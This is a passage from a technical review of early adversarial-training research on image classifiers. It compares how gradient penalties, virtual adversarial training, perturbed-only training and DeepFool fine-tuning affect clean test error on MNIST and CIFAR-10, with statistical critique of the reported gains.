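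So a small perturbation may have no regularising effect. When all weights start at zero, ordinary gradient descent on the squared error also ends at the exact fit with the smallest L2 norm. Below the threshold, L2 adversarial training therefore produces the same model, with the same clean test error.

Larger perturbations can help. Ribeiro and colleagues predicted a trait of wheat plants from their genes. With 1,000 genetic features, both the lasso and L∞ adversarial training, each at its best setting, clearly beat the exact fit with the smallest L1 norm. With more features, the three methods performed about equally well. Adversarial training has one practical advantage over the lasso, because a suitable ε, unlike a suitable λ, does not depend on how noisy the measurements are.

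Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, analysed L2 adversarial training by stochastic gradient descent on a stream of random, normally distributed inputs. For squared error with a single class of inputs, the risk evolves, up to constant factors, as it would in ordinary training with an L2 penalty and a learning rate that both change during training. If training converges, it reaches a ridge solution whose penalty depends on the ratio between the size of the weights and the remaining prediction error.

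Sabelli's model trains on a fresh example at every step, so there is no fixed training set to overfit. The best unpenalised weights have the lowest possible clean error, and the penalty moves the solution away from them. With a limited training set, this shift can prevent overfitting. So even in these linear models, whether adversarial training helps depends on both the amount of data and the attack.

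### The input-gradient penalty in deep networks

A deep network has no such exact formula, because its gradient changes as the image changes. For a small enough change δ, however,

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + δ·∇ₓJ

and the largest value of the right-hand side over all changes of size ε is J(x) + ε‖∇ₓJ‖₊, again with the dual norm. Under an L∞ attack the extra term is ε times the sum of the absolute pixel gradients. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, pointed out that a half-and-half mixture of clean and adversarial losses gives this term a weight of ε/2. The 2014 objective is therefore roughly the ordinary loss plus 0.125 times the L1 norm of the input gradient.

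Penalties on the input gradient are older than adversarial examples and were first used to lower test error. Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, reasoned that a network generalises better if small changes to an input do not change its output. They added the squared L2 norm of the input gradient to the loss. Training then takes two backward passes, one to find the input gradient and another to find how its size depends on the weights. The penalty is the same as the first-order version of training against L2 attacks, except that the norm is squared.

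In a linear model, small weights are equivalent to small input gradients. This equivalence fails with hidden layers, because the gradient at an image depends on which units are active there and on how the layers combine. A gradient penalty can leave weights large if their effects cancel or if they feed inactive units, while weight decay shrinks them regardless.

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015) derived a penalty for attacks measured by any p-norm in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*. Setting p = ∞ gives the fast gradient sign method. Setting p = 1 puts the whole perturbation into the pixel with the largest gradient, so the penalty acts on that pixel alone. They preferred p = 2, which moves the image along the gradient and treats all directions alike, and reported a very low MNIST error with it. They also noted that the penalty adapts to each image. The gradient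 of the cross-entropy loss contains the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct label, so the gradient shrinks when the network is confident and correct, as in the logistic case.

### Random noise as a weaker penalty

Random noise also acts as a gradient penalty, though a much weaker one. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, expanded the loss for inputs with small random noise added. Because the noise is as likely to be positive as negative, the first-order term averages to zero. The second-order term includes a penalty on the squared gradients of the network's outputs, multiplied by the noise variance. Penalties on squared derivatives are known as Tikhonov regularisation. The second-order term also contains second derivatives, but Bishop showed that these drop out near the minimum if the data are plentiful and the network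 is flexible enough to predict the average target for each input.

An attack of size ε thus adds a penalty proportional to ε, while the penalty from noise is proportional to ε². The difference widens as more pixels carry weight. If the earlier logistic model with ‖w‖₁ = 4 spreads its weight evenly over all 784 pixels, random changes of ±0.25 at margin 1 add about 0.0001 to the average loss, whereas an attack of the same size adds 0.38. If only 50 pixels carry weight, the noise adds 0.002.

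The noise controls of 2014 used the same ε as the attack, so they compared a strong penalty with a very weak one. If such a control fails to lower clean test error, the noise may have been too weak, which would not show that random directions are useless. A fairer control would tune the amount of noise separately.

### When the approximation fails

The first-order expansion is reliable only if the gradient stays nearly constant over the whole perturbation. Logistic regression is a convenient check, because the exact answer is available. For an image with a margin of 3:

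| Fall in margin, ε‖w‖₁ | Loss added, exact | Loss added, first-order estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0050 | 0.0047 |
| 1 | 0.078 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 2.08 | 0.24 |

The bottom row is plausible. The ordinary 3-versus-7 model classified 98.4% of clean digits correctly but only about 1% of attacked ones, so the attack must have lowered the margin by more than the clean margin of almost every image. This model's score is linear, so the error comes only from the curvature of the loss function.

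Deep networks also add curvature, because their output can be flat at a training image and steep a short distance away, for instance where a hidden unit switches on. A gradient penalty measures the slope only at the original image. Adversarial training computes the loss at the altered image, so it can capture some of the increase in loss between the two, although a single gradient step may still miss the direction that increases the loss most.

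Simon-Gabriel and colleagues warned that higher-order terms could dominate for perturbations of finite size, but in their experiments the first-order term dominated, and gradient penalties behaved much like adversarial training. However, they were concerned with changes too small for a person to notice, whereas ε = 0.25 changes every MNIST pixel by a quarter of its range, which is plainly visible. The expansion is a reason to expect some regularisation at this size, but it can't be used to predict how much, and the 2014 results are not a test of gradient penalties.

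### Weight decay on LeNet

Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, revisited the 2014 finding that L1 weight decay had not helped a maxout network. They instead used L2 weight decay to train two versions of LeNet, a small convolutional network, on all ten MNIST digits. The weight decay coefficient was 0.0001 for one and 0.1 for the other, and both trained for 50 epochs with otherwise identical settings. Test error was 1.6% with low weight decay and 1.2% with high. The network with high weight decay also had nearly equal training and test errors, and needed larger perturbations to fool it.

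Tanay and Griffin described high weight decay as a simple form of adversarial training, because correctly classified images still contribute to the loss and are pushed further from the boundary. The improvement matches the one that Szegedy's group reported for adversarial training in 2013, in a different network, and is just as hard to attribute to the choice of test images. But each figure comes from a single run, and an error rate of 1.6% is a weak baseline, about twice that of the small convolutional network that Yadav and Bottou tested. The result does suggest that the failure of L1 weight decay in 2014 is weak evidence about weight decay in general. Tanay and Griffin found that weight decay seemed to help less against adversarial examples in deeper, more non-linear models.

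### Smoothness and clean test error

None of these derivations implies that a smoother function has lower clean test error on a given dataset. The smoothest classifier assigns every image the same label and gets about 90% of MNIST wrong. A gradient penalty helps only if the steepness it removes came from quirks of the training images, and it does harm if the network uses that steepness to tell digits apart.

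Suppose one pixel were always 0.1 brighter in 7s than in 3s. That pixel alone would separate the two classes perfectly. But an attacker who can change it by 0.25 can reverse the difference, so logistic regression trained only on perturbed images gives the pixel a weight of exactly zero.

Tanay and Griffin saw both effects in linear classifiers. For every pair of MNIST digits, they trained 81 support vector machines, which are linear classifiers with a slightly different loss, using L2 penalties from very weak to very strong. Stronger penalties moved the boundary further from the average training image, which made the classifier harder to fool. Test error was lowest at an intermediate strength and rose on either side.

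Generalisation theory does not settle whether adversarial training lowers clean test error either. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (Hosseini, Cao and Sayed, 2025) derives a bound on generalisation error for convex losses that increases with larger perturbations and longer training, and its logistic-regression experiments follow the same pattern. In work of this kind, "generalisation error" usually means the generalisation gap, not clean test error.

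Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that training deep networks past the point of lowest training loss could still raise test accuracy, but that the last few points of accuracy came with much larger input gradients. They also found that gradients differed strikingly between training and test images. Training applies the penalty only to the training images, so a network can be smooth around the digits it has seen but steep around new ones.

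## Repetitions with other networks and controls in 2015

The 2014 gains all came from maxout networks trained with dropout, and Goodfellow and colleagues reported no clean test error for their noise controls. Four papers from 2015 tried adversarial training on other networks, and one included a properly tuned noise control.

### Five training methods in one network

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison of the period in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015). They trained a network with four hidden layers of 1,200, 600, 300 and 150 rectified linear units on the permutation-invariant task. The network had no dropout but used batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs to each unit to keep their mean and spread steady across a batch of images.

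For each method, they trained on 50,000 digits and chose the perturbation size that did best on the other 10,000 training digits. They then retrained on all 60,000 with ten different seeds for the initial weights and averaged the test errors:

| Training method | Perturbation sizes tried | Clean test error | Fewer mistakes than ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 1.11% | – |
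| Random perturbations | 5 to 15 (L2) | 0.843% | 27 |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 0.05 to 0.1 (L∞) | 0.788% | 32 |
| Adversarial, L2 | 1 to 3 (L2) | 0.708% | 40 |
| Virtual adversarial | 1 to 3 (L2) | 0.637% | 47 |

Miyato's group got the L∞ result without dropout, and it is very close to the 0.782% that Goodfellow and colleagues got from their wide maxout network. Miyato's group did not also train their own network with dropout, so we can't tell from their comparison whether adversarial training improves on dropout.

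The choice of seed cannot explain these differences. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) gave the same averages to two decimals and added the standard deviation between seeds, which was six test images for ordinary training and three to five for the other methods. (Six is also the figure assumed earlier for the wide maxout baseline.) With ten runs each, even the gap of five or six images between random and L∞ perturbations is about four standard errors, counting only variation between seeds.

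The choice of test digits also adds noise. If switching from random to L∞ perturbations changed the network's chance of misreading a digit by 30 percentage points, up or down, for 60 of the test digits and made no difference to the rest, another sample of digits would typically shift the gap by a little over two images. Adding the seed noise would bring the standard error to nearly three images. On these invented but plausible numbers, a gap of five or six images is borderline, and a gap of 14 is hard to attribute to chance.

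### Virtual adversarial training

Virtual adversarial training, which had the lowest error, perturbs each image to make the network's predictions differ as much as possible from its predictions on the clean image, whether or not those were right. It therefore does not use labels to make its perturbations, unlike the fast gradient sign method, which perturbs the image to make the correct answer less likely.

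It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the network gives the ten digits probabilities pₖ on the clean image and qₖ on the altered one, then

KL(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ·log(pₖ/qₖ)

This is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. With only two classes, a shift from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4) has a divergence of 0.23. Training minimises the ordinary loss on the clean image plus the divergence caused by the worst change r of L2 norm at most ε:

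J(θ, x, y) + λ·max KL(p(x)‖p(x + r))

Miyato and colleagues kept λ at 1 and tuned only ε. Like the mixed objective of 2014, this keeps a clean loss term throughout.

A single gradient step from the clean image cannot find r, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero when r is zero, so its gradient there is also zero. For small r, the divergence is approximately ½·rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of its second derivatives. The r of a given length that increases the divergence most therefore points along the dominant eigenvector of H, the direction in which the predictions are most sensitive.

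H has 784 rows and 784 columns and is different for every image, so computing its eigenvectors directly would be far too slow. Miyato and colleagues approximated the dominant one by power iteration:

1. Draw a random direction d of length 1.
2. Move a tiny distance from the image along d and compute the gradient of the divergence there. This gradient is approximately proportional to Hd.
3. Rescale the gradient to length 1 and use it as the new d.
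4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 if necessary, then set r = εd.

Multiplying by H stretches d most along the most sensitive direction. Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and d starts at (0.1, 0.995), almost entirely along the second. One step turns it into (0.995, 0.099). In the experiments, one step was enough, and more made little difference. Computing the gradient of the whole penalty takes at most three forward and backward passes.

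When they updated the weights, they treated r as fixed, as Goodfellow and colleagues had done with their perturbations. They also treated the predictions on the clean image as fixed, so that the update changed only the predictions on the altered image. Both simplifications lowered test error.

The missing label matters most when the network is confidently wrong. In logistic regression, the label-free penalty is roughly ½·σ(m)(1 − σ(m))·ε²·‖w‖₂², which is the same for a margin m of 3 as for −3. The penalty therefore shrinks on confident mistakes as well as on confident correct answers, and correcting the mistakes is left to the ordinary loss. Label-based adversarial training penalises confident mistakes most heavily.

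### What the adversarial direction adds

The random control in Miyato and colleagues' experiment is virtual adversarial training without the power iteration. It keeps the KL penalty but perturbs each image in a random direction. This removed 27 test errors, more than four fifths of the 32 that L∞ adversarial training removed. Adversarial perturbations removed about five more errors than random ones under the L∞ norm and 14 more under the L2 norm.

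These two comparisons change the penalty as well as the direction, because label-based adversarial training uses the loss on the correct label and the control uses the KL divergence. Virtual adversarial training matches the control more closely, and it misclassified 21 fewer images than the control did. So the adversarial direction does seem to help, but most of L∞ training's improvement over an unregularised network did not depend on it.

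However, the random perturbations had to be much larger. Changing every pixel by 0.05 to 0.1 gives an L2 norm of 1.4 to 2.8, so the two kinds of label-based attack were similar in length, while the random perturbations had norms of 5 to 15. A large difference was to be expected, because in a linear model an adversarial change moves the score about 28 times as far as a typical random change of the same length.

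The result is compatible with the noise controls of 2014, because those measured only resistance to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues used two kinds of noise, one of which changed each pixel by ±0.25. That noise has an L2 norm of 7, which is within the range that Miyato's group searched, so it may well have lowered the maxout network's error on clean images too.

The L∞ method may have been at a disadvantage, because the search only went up to 0.1 and so excluded the 0.25 used in 2014. The 2017 follow-up kept that limit but widened the range for random perturbations to 1–50. The random result stayed at 0.84%, so a restricted search is unlikely to explain why random perturbations did worse.

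Miyato and colleagues also tested in 2017 whether random perturbations do worse only because they make the training updates noisier. On MNIST, the relative noise in the gradient of the penalty was up to three times as large with random directions as with virtual adversarial ones. They averaged nine random perturbations per update to bring the noise down to a similar level, and set the penalty's weight to 7, which worked best. Random perturbations still did worse with both methods at ε = 2, so noisier updates are probably not the whole explanation. The random penalty was not negligible either, since for small perturbations a weight of 7 at ε = 2 is equivalent to a weight of 1 at about ε = 5.3.

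The direction matters far more when there are few labels. Neither penalty needs them, so Miyato and colleagues could apply both to unlabelled digits as well:

| Labelled training digits | Random perturbations | Virtual adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| 1,000 | 1.58% | 1.27% |
| 60,000 | 0.84% | 0.64% |

The first two rows average three runs each, and the results with random perturbations varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 1.30 and 0.54 points. The difference with 1,000 labels could therefore be luck, but the difference with 100 is very unlikely to be. The 2015 paper reported a similar result on two artificial problems with only 16 training points in 100 dimensions. Averaged over 50 repetitions, label-based and virtual adversarial training both had much lower test error than random perturbations, dropout or L2 weight decay. The method is still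 used to learn from few labels. For example, *Semi-Supervised Learning for Lensed Quasar Detection* (2025) applied it to astronomical images.

The ordering also held on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 labels. A convolutional network with dropout had 6.67% error, which fell to 6.30% with random perturbations and 5.81% with virtual adversarial training, averaged over three runs. Here the random perturbations accounted for a little under half of the total gain.

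### Training on perturbed digits alone

Every method in Miyato's comparison included a loss term for the clean digits, and ordinary training used only that term. Nøkland (2015), in *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient*, dropped that term. The networks started from random weights and trained only on altered digits, which the fast gradient sign method generated anew at every step.

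The perturbation size was 0.08, about a third of the 2014 value. Nøkland used no dropout, batch normalisation, weight decay or early stopping, and trained every network for 150 epochs. The test errors below average the last ten epochs of five runs. Each network had two hidden layers, and the baselines come from earlier papers by other groups:

| Hidden units | Published baseline, 800 per layer | Perturbed-only, 400 per layer | Perturbed-only, 800 per layer | Perturbed-only, 1,200 per layer |
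|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.60% | 1.15% | 1.00% | 0.95% |
| Hyperbolic tangent | 1.49% | 1.04% | 1.01% | 1.07% |
| Rectified linear | 1.40% | 0.83% | 0.78% | 0.78% |

In Nøkland's headline results, error fell from 1.60% to 0.95% with logistic units and from 1.40% to 0.78% with rectified linear units. The logistic result compares a network with 1,200 units per layer to a published one with 800. At equal width, the three kinds of network made 60, 48 and 62 fewer mistakes than the published baselines.

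These gaps are large, but nobody knows how much of each is due to adversarial training. The baseline networks may have had different learning rates, batch sizes, initial weights and training lengths, and such choices matter a great deal on MNIST. The ordinary network in Miyato's comparison, which also used rectified linear units, reached 1.11% error with batch normalisation. If Nøkland's set-up could reach 1.11% without adversarial training, the gain would be 33 images instead of 62. That would still be about 2.4 standard errors, treating the two scores as independent.

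Nøkland trained ordinary networks with 400 rectified linear units per layer to measure resistance to attack. Adversarial examples made for one of them at ε = 0.25 fooled another ordinary network 22% of the time, but an adversarially trained network of the same size only 4% of the time. Nøkland did not report the ordinary networks' clean test error, which would have supplied the missing baseline.

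Nøkland also used the test set in initial experiments, before switching to a validation set to improve the settings. This probably matters less than the borrowed baselines. If someone ran a dozen equally good settings once each and kept the one with the lowest test error, a standard deviation of six images between runs would make that setting look about ten images better than it really was. Some of that advantage would disappear with new seeds. Ten images is a small part of a gap of 60, but it would be enough to cancel most of the smaller gains reported on MNIST.

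The experiment is good evidence that a network can do well on clean digits without training on them directly. Error on the clean training digits fell to zero, so the networks did not underfit. Galloway and colleagues trained a logistic regression only on perturbed 3s and 7s, and it did much worse on clean digits than an ordinary model. But their model was linear and faced perturbations of 0.25, a far harder task than a network with hidden layers faces with perturbations of 0.08.

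### Mixed results on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Nøkland ran the baselines too, again averaging five runs. The experiments compared two ways of preparing the images. Simple normalisation shifts and rescales all the pixel values by the same amounts. ZCA whitening also removes the correlations between pixels, which exaggerates fine detail relative to broad patches of colour. Test errors were as follows:

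| Network | Training | Whitened images | Simple normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Ordinary | 62.72% | 40.57% |
| Fully connected | Adversarial | 55.87% | 38.87% |
| Fully connected | Dropout | 55.45% | 39.51% |
| Fully connected | Dropout and adversarial | 52.79% | 39.00% |
| Convolutional | Ordinary | 14.50% | 15.65% |
| Convolutional | Adversarial | 13.62% | 17.09% |
| Convolutional | Dropout | 12.97% | 15.95% |
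| Convolutional | Dropout and adversarial | 12.55% | 16.00% |

Adversarial training helped the fully connected network on both whitened and simply normalised images, and did about as well as dropout. In the convolutional network without dropout, it removed 88 mistakes on whitened images but added 144 on normalised ones. That increase is about ten times the standard error between seeds and, even without pairing, nearly three times the standard error from the choice of test images, so the harm looks real. In the convolutional network with dropout, adversarial training removed 42 mistakes on whitened images and made practically no difference on normalised ones.

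Nøkland concluded that both adversarial training and dropout depend heavily on preprocessing in convolutional networks, but did not explain why. A poorly chosen perturbation size, ε, may be part of the reason. Nøkland increased ε until the validation result was best, and reported one value for each network, 0.01 for the convolutional one. But changing a whitened pixel by 0.01 alters the original image differently from changing a simply normalised pixel by 0.01. Setting ε to zero gives ordinary training, so a separate search on the simply normalised images should not have settled on a value that did so much worse than ordinary training. Nøkland probably used a value that suited the whitened images on the others too.

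### Maxout networks and LeNet

The remaining MNIST results from 2015 involve stronger baselines, which leave less room for improvement. Lyu and colleagues used the maxout networks of 2013 and kept their dropout, but moved each digit an L2 distance of 1 along its loss gradient. Like Nøkland, they minimised the loss on altered digits only. Their network had 0.78% error on the permutation-invariant task, compared with the 0.94% Goodfellow and colleagues had reported for the same network without adversarial training.

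That is 16 fewer mistakes, or 1.2 standard errors if the two scores are independent. The best maxout result of 2014 beat the same baseline by the same margin, but used a network more than six times as wide. Lyu's group reported no such change in width. They also did little tuning that could have favoured their method. They chose the distance from four values (0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2) using a network with sigmoid units, and tried no other setting in the maxout networks. But they did not rerun the baseline or report repeated runs. The sigmoid network reached 0.93% error, but they gave no baseline for it.

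The published maxout baseline with convolutions had an error of 0.45%. Lyu and colleagues got 0.41% with L∞ perturbations and 0.39% with L2 perturbations, which is four and six fewer mistakes. Gaps this small are weak evidence of an improvement. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) compared four MNIST models whose clean scores differed by at most ten test images, and called their ordering inconclusive.

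The successful L∞ results of 2015 all came from perturbations less than half the size used in 2014. Lyu's group found that 0.1 worked better than 0.25 in the convolutional network, Nøkland used 0.08, and Miyato's group searched only up to 0.1.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) mainly studied resistance to attack in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, but also reported accuracy on clean digits. Their method trains on perturbed digits alone, using an L2 norm, and they compared it with the mixed objective of 2014. They drew their own random split of 50,000 training and 10,000 evaluation digits, so their error rates are not directly comparable with those on the official test set.

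Their results with fully connected networks cannot show whether adversarial training improves generalisation, because the adversarial methods used much larger networks than the baselines. Ordinary training gave 2.3% error with two layers of 100 units, dropout gave 1.8% with layers of 200, and the two adversarial methods gave 0.9% and 1.0% with layers of 500. The extra units alone could account for much of the difference.

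The comparison on LeNet is fairer. Huang and colleagues reported 0.88% error with ordinary training and 0.78% with dropout. Adding the mixed objective to dropout gave 0.63%, and adding their own method instead gave 0.66%. These networks made 15 and 12 fewer mistakes than the one trained with dropout alone, differences of 1.3 and 1.0 standard errors if the networks' errors are treated as independent. Huang and colleagues reported no repeated runs.

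Differences between two versions of the paper give some idea of how unstable such figures are. In the earlier version, Huang and colleagues reported LeNet errors of 0.84% for ordinary training and 0.68% for their method, a gap of 16 images that grew to 22 in the later version. The error of the ordinary fully connected network, with the same stated size, rose from 2.0% to 2.3% between versions. That change is about 30 images, twice the best gain over dropout on LeNet.

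The evidence on whether L2 perturbations are better than L∞ ones also comes mainly from Miyato's ten-seed averages, where L2 gave eight fewer misclassified test images. In Lyu's single results, L2 gave two fewer with convolutions and six fewer without, the latter compared with the 0.84% error rate reported for L∞ in 2014.

### The MNIST results side by side

Only Miyato's and Huang's groups ran their own MNIST baselines, and only Miyato's reported repeated runs of both the baseline and the adversarial methods. The gains in Nøkland's and Lyu's experiments are relative to error rates published by others. The table compares networks of equal width for Nøkland and uses dropout alone as the baseline for Huang's LeNet.

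| Source | Method | Baseline | Result | Runs | Choice of ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miyato and colleagues | Random perturbations | 1.11%, own | 0.843% | 10 | Validation digits |
| Miyato and colleagues | Adversarial, L∞ | 1.11%, own | 0.788% | 10 | Validation digits |
| Miyato and colleagues | Adversarial, L2 | 1.11%, own | 0.708% | 10 | Validation digits |
| Miyato and colleagues | Virtual adversarial, L2 | 1.11%, own | 0.637% | 10 | Validation digits |
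| Nøkland | Perturbed-only, L∞, logistic units | 1.60%, published | 1.00% | 5 | 0.08 throughout; early experiments used the test set |
| Nøkland | Perturbed-only, L∞, rectified linear units | 1.40%, published | 0.78% | 5 | 0.08 throughout; early experiments used the test set |
| Lyu and colleagues | Perturbed-only, L2, maxout with dropout | 0.94%, published | 0.78% | No repeats reported | Carried over from a sigmoid network |
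| Lyu and colleagues | Perturbed-only, L2, convolutional maxout with dropout | 0.45%, published | 0.39% | No repeats reported | Carried over from a sigmoid network |
| Huang and colleagues | Mixed objective, LeNet with dropout | 0.78%, own | 0.63% | No repeats reported | Not stated |
| Huang and colleagues | Perturbed-only, L2, LeNet with dropout | 0.78%, own | 0.66% | No repeats reported | Not stated |

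## The contrary result of 2015 from fine-tuning on adversarial examples

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) fine-tuned networks that were already trained, using adversarial examples for a few more epochs. In all the other experiments that lowered the error on clean digits, networks trained on adversarial examples from the start. Fine-tuning LeNet on examples from the fast gradient sign method raised its error on clean MNIST digits from about 1% to 4.4%. Fine-tuning on examples from the paper's own new attack, also called DeepFool, seemed to lower the error slightly.

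### The DeepFool attack

The fast gradient sign method changes an image by an amount the user fixes in advance, which may or may not be enough to fool the network. DeepFool searches for the smallest change, measured by the L2 norm, that makes the network give a different answer.

For a linear model, that change has an exact formula. Suppose the model chooses between two classes by the sign of a score f(x) = wᵀx + b. The images with a score of zero form a flat boundary, and the shortest way to reach it is to move at right angles to it:

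r = −f(x)·w / ‖w‖₂²

Take the three-pixel model used earlier to illustrate the fast gradient sign method, which has weights of 2, −3 and 1. Its score on the original image is 1.2, and the squares of its weights add up to 14, so each pixel changes by −1.2/14 times its weight:

| Pixel | Original value | Weight | Change | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 2 | −0.171 | 0.629 |
| 2 | 0.30 | −3 | +0.257 | 0.557 |
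| 3 | 0.50 | 1 | −0.086 | 0.414 |

The new score is exactly zero. To get across the boundary, DeepFool multiplies the total change by 1.02, which brings the score to −0.024.

The change in the table has an L2 norm of 0.32. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the same amount, however small its weight. To reach the same boundary, it has to change each pixel by 0.20, which gives an L2 norm of 0.35. The difference is small here because the three weights are similar in size. It is much larger when a few pixels have far larger weights than the rest.

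A deep network's boundary is curved, so DeepFool works in steps. It replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current image, moves to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats from there until the network's answer changes. With ten classes, it estimates the distance to each of the nine other classes k as

|fₖ − f_c| / ‖∇fₖ − ∇f_c‖₂

where c is the class that the network gave the original image, and steps towards the nearest. The runner-up is not always the nearest class. If one class trails by 1 point and the gradient difference has length 1, it is at distance 1. Another that trails by 2 points, with a gradient difference of length 4, is at distance 0.5.

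Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noted that this procedure is greedy and may not find the smallest change. For example, if a model has a single input x and the score 4 − x², then at x = 1 the score is 3 and the slope is −2, so the linear approximation reaches zero at x = 2.5. The true boundary is at x = 2, but the model's answer has already changed at 2.5, so DeepFool stops there with a change of 1.5 instead of the necessary 1.

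This happens in real networks too. In *SuperDeepFool*, which presents an improved attack, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) found that DeepFool typically overshoots the boundary. On a CIFAR-10 network, its perturbations usually still worked when shrunk by nearly a tenth. DeepFool also often approached the boundary at the wrong angle. Correcting both problems reduced the median L2 norm from 0.15 to 0.10 in one comparison.

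### The size of the perturbations

The fast gradient sign method overshoots by much more. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needed a value of ε for it and, for lack of a general rule, chose the smallest that made each network misclassify 90% of the images. They then compared the average L2 norm of the perturbations, as a fraction of the norm of the image:

| Network | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | L-BFGS search of 2013 |
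|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| NIN (CIFAR-10) | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.024 |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.039 |

NIN (Network in Network) is a deeper convolutional network than LeNet. The fully connected network has hidden layers of 500 and 150 units.

The fast-gradient-sign perturbations were 3.5 to 5 times as large as DeepFool's, partly because of the 90% rule. DeepFool gives each image its own perturbation size, whereas the rule sets one ε for all images. That ε has to be large enough to fool some of the most resistant images, so it changes the others far more than necessary.

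Later measurements make it possible to estimate ε in pixel units. In *Deep Defense*, Yan, Guo and Zhang (2018) measured DeepFool's perturbations on the MNIST LeNet that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had published. The perturbations had an average L2 norm of 1.48, or 0.205 as a fraction of the image's norm, so the images had a norm of about 7.2 as the network received them. A fast-gradient-sign perturbation with the same norm as the image would then change each of the 784 pixels by about 0.26, almost the same as the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues had used. The same calculation gives about 0.10 for the fully connected network.

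Yan and colleagues also measured the smallest fast-gradient-sign step that fooled these networks. It averaged about 0.13 for LeNet and 0.05 for a fully connected network of the same design, roughly half the estimates above.

DeepFool was also fast enough to attack a whole training set. On a laptop, it took 110 milliseconds per image for the MNIST LeNet, compared with 20 milliseconds for the fast gradient sign method and more than four seconds for the L-BFGS search. At those speeds, perturbing 60,000 digits would take a little under two hours with DeepFool and nearly three days with L-BFGS.

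### The fine-tuning experiment

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned each of the four networks separately on DeepFool and fast-gradient-sign examples. They trained for five more epochs at half the previous learning rate, using only perturbed training images. They did not regenerate these images as the network changed. As a control, they also ran five more epochs on the original training images.

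The final version of the paper gives these errors on clean test images:

| Network | Clean | DeepFool examples | Fast-gradient-sign examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 1% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| NIN (CIFAR-10) | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

Fine-tuning on fast-gradient-sign examples made all four networks less accurate. The MNIST LeNet made 340 more mistakes, a gap of about 15 standard errors even if the two scores are treated as independent. The gaps for the other three networks are between 10 and 19 standard errors. Luck with the test images or the random seed could not plausibly explain differences this large. By comparison, the 2014 improvement was only ten images.

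The evidence that DeepFool examples help is much weaker. After fine-tuning on them, each network made about 20 fewer mistakes on MNIST, a difference of 1.5 standard errors for LeNet and 1.1 for the fully connected network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported no repeated runs.

A paired test could strengthen the LeNet result, because fine-tuned networks that start from the same weights probably still share many mistakes. A gap of 20 images would be significant in McNemar's test if the networks shared at least 43 mistakes. But the published figures are rounded, and Yan and colleagues measured the original LeNet's error as 0.98%, so the true gap could be from 13 to 23 images. A gap of 13 would be significant only if the networks shared at least 73 mistakes.

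A bigger problem is that the "clean" column may not be a control at all. All four of its figures are the same as the errors reported for the networks before any fine-tuning, which would be a remarkable coincidence after five more epochs of training. An earlier version of the paper gave different clean figures for three of the networks (0.9%, 1.8% and 20.5%), which look more like the results of extra training. It also gave NIN an error of 12.6% after fine-tuning on DeepFool examples, not 11.2%. The choice of version changes the apparent benefit of DeepFool a lot:

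| Network | Fewer mistakes, final version | Fewer mistakes, earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 20 | 10 |
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 20 | 30 |
| NIN (CIFAR-10) | 30 | −110 |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 260 | 50 |

In the final version, only the CIFAR-10 LeNet has a DeepFool gain clearly larger than chance, at 4.5 standard errors. Most of that gain disappears in the earlier version, which suggests that the network had not finished learning and that more training on clean images would have helped it almost as much.

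The errors after fast-gradient-sign fine-tuning are identical in both versions, so the damage does not depend on which control is right. However, the earlier version describes its figures as test errors after the first extra epoch, which leaves some doubt about whether the damage came from one epoch of fine-tuning or five.

### The explanation from "overly perturbed" images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues blamed the size of the perturbations. They argued that the fast gradient sign method produces "overly perturbed" images that are unlikely to occur in the test data, and that training on them therefore fits the network to the wrong distribution. They compared this to ordinary data augmentation, in which slightly rotated or shifted copies of an image can help a network but heavily distorted ones harm it.

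They had noticed a similar pattern in robustness, which they measured by the average size of the perturbation that DeepFool needed to fool a network. Fine-tuning on DeepFool examples made the MNIST networks about 50% more robust, while fast-gradient-sign examples made them less robust. To test whether size was the reason, they multiplied DeepFool's perturbations by two and by three and fine-tuned on the results. The network became less robust as the perturbations grew.

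This check is sensible because it changes the length of the perturbations but not their direction. But they reported only robustness, not clean test error, and one can change without the other. In a later review, *The Robustness of Deep Networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017) pointed out that a classifier can get every image right by relying on a brightness difference too small to see, which makes it very easy to fool. So the drop in robustness makes their explanation of the clean errors more plausible but does not confirm it.

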